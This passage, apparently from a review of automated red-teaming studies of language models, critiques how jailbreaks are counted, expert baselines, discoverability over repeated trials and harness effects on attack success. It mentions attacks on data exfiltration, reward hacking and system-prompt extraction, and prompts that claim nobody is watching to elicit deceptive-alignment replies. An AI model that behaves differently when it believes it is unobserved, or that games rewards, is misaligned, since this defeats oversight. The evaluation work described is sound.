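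In the data-exfiltration example, a supposed researcher asked for samples of training data and received a credit card number. Most of its digits run in sequence, as they might in an invented example. The later version describes the data as fabricated and says it could not be verified as training data. Convincing fake personal data can cause harm, but a developer would fix that problem differently from a leak of real training data.

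### Counting vulnerabilities and setting the human baseline

Each of the 47 vulnerabilities is a single prompt, and Wei and colleagues give no rule for deciding when two prompts expose the same weakness. Their evolutionary search is designed to produce variations of earlier prompts, and a filter for similar wording removes only some of the duplicates. For example, two prompts about different subjects may both work because they include a statement that nobody is watching, and one round of training might fix both.

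The Llama Scout findings raise the same problem. A developer might need far fewer than 401 repairs to fix the 401 jailbreaks, which used only three attacks and at most four transforms. The jailbreaks involve at most 68 goals, because the campaign had no others. Each goal had 15 combinations of attack and transform, so the jailbreaks involve at least 27 goals if no combination ran twice.

No single unit suits every purpose. Counting goals shows how many kinds of unwanted content the model produced, and technique coverage shows how many kinds of attack succeeded. Cloudflare's criterion, whether one fix would resolve several findings, is the most useful for planning repairs. But it is harder to apply to a model than to source code, because nobody knows in advance what a round of training will fix. Reporting the number of prompts, goals and techniques together would at least keep readers from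 confusing them.

The duplicates also affect the comparison with people. For the manual baseline, three experts with more than five years' experience brainstormed attacks for each category in eight-hour sessions and checked one another's results.

| Method | Vulnerabilities | High severity | Found per hour | Share of flagged replies that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 8% |
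| Random prompts | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 23% |
| Known templates | 18 | 6 | 2.2 | 15% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 | 9 | 2.9 | 12% |
| New framework | 47 | 21 | 5.9 | 11% |

The advertised 3.9-fold improvement compares the 47 vulnerabilities the framework found with the experts' 12. It is a comparison of speed, since the hourly rates match these totals divided by eight hours. A program that produces many variations has an advantage on this measure unless someone merges the duplicates. The experts were also not a demanding baseline, because known templates found more vulnerabilities than they did. The framework found about twice as many vulnerabilities as AdvPrompter. A larger share of the experts' findings had high severity, 67% against 45% for the framework.

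The framework's 11% error rate is the share of flagged replies that were wrongly flagged. The comparable figure in the worked example is about 60%, not 3%. A reader needs to know whether a "false positive rate" is a share of all the failures or of the findings.

### What changed between versions of the paper

The first version of the paper calls GPT-OSS-20B "hypothetical", although OpenAI had released a real model with that name in August 2025, so it is unclear what the researchers tested. The later version lists OpenAI's documentation for the real model in its references and keeps the headline figures. It also adds experiments on the search's constraints and summarizes the sample conversations in its case studies instead of quoting them.

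The later version's conclusion presents the 3.9-fold figure as an improvement over "existing baselines", but the table above does not support that claim. The first version's abstract correctly limits the comparison to manual testing.

Another result in the first version is hard to reconcile with its description. Wei and colleagues tested defenses on the same 47 prompts, ten of which concerned reward hacking, and reported that input filtering blocked 85.2% of the reward-hacking attempts. Running ten prompts once can only give a multiple of 10%, so that figure must come from many repeated runs or some other calculation. This discrepancy and the word "hypothetical" are good reasons to treat the study as a description of a method until someone repeats the measurements on the real model.

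### Discoverability, or how often one attack works

As AutoRISE's repeated tests showed, a prompt that worked once may have worked by chance. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposed measuring each attack's discoverability, which is its expected success rate over repeated trials. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues sent each of 384 attacks to the target 50 times, always in a new conversation, and divided the number of successes by 50. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge. Many of the attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often.

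An overall success rate hides this difference. Suppose one attacker writes 100 prompts that each work 10% of the time, and another writes ten that always work and 90 that never do. Both have a success rate of 10% with one try per prompt. But the developer can easily reproduce all ten of the second attacker's successes, while only about one of the first attacker's ten would recur on the next try.

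Freenor and colleagues also used discoverability to improve the attacker. They selected pairs of attacks with similar meanings but very different success rates, and had a model use the contrast to write additions to the attacker's instructions. The new attacks succeeded more often than those produced by the same procedure with only one try per attack. The repeated tries require far more conversations, 19,200 for 384 attacks tried 50 times each. Even an attack that fails 50 times in a row could have a true success rate as high as about 6%.

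Repetition can also expose random mistakes by the judge. With a 3% error rate, the judge would flag a useless attack once or twice in 50 trials on average, but almost never 20 times. Repetition does not help with consistent mistakes, since a judge that always confuses a role-played confession with real deception will make the same error in all 50 trials. Wei and colleagues report that the deceptive-alignment reply recurred in seven of ten attempts with similar prompts. This suggests that the model readily writes such text, but it does not establish whether the text is role-play or real deception.

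### The harness as part of the result

Lasso's experiment also tested how much the harness affects an attacker's success. Five models each attempted 20 attack missions five times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 1,000 runs. The instructions, tool and targets were the same in both. Average success was almost the same in the two harnesses, but results for individual models could differ greatly. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in one harness and once in the other, according to TechTalks.

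That gap came from a compatibility problem. The second harness, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, needed a translation layer to work with other companies' models, and Kimi's attacks averaged one turn there instead of 14.3. A tester who saw only the second result would have underestimated Kimi as an attacker or overestimated the targets' resistance to attack. Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall rates were also similar, but it was better at extracting system prompts in one harness and at eliciting harmful content in the other.

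The harness also affected a safety filter outside the models. On the same four missions, Microsoft's Azure service blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from one harness and none from the other, because the two formatted their requests differently. Testers should record blocked requests and broken connections separately from attacks that the target itself resisted.

Evidence from ordinary coding tasks is mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness helped about as much as choosing the best model. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran the same 80 tasks in a vendor's harness and a neutral one, and the average scores differed by only 1.25 percentage points for each of two models. But for Claude Opus 4.8, the vendor's harness did 9 points worse on one type of task and almost 24 points better on another. Arjmandi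 divided the tasks into types after seeing the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

Some apparent harness effects are only random variation. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study that included 45 especially hard tasks. Changing the harness altered the outcome on 13% of them, and so did rerunning the same harness. Before comparing two attackers or two harnesses, testers should therefore repeat one setup unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance.
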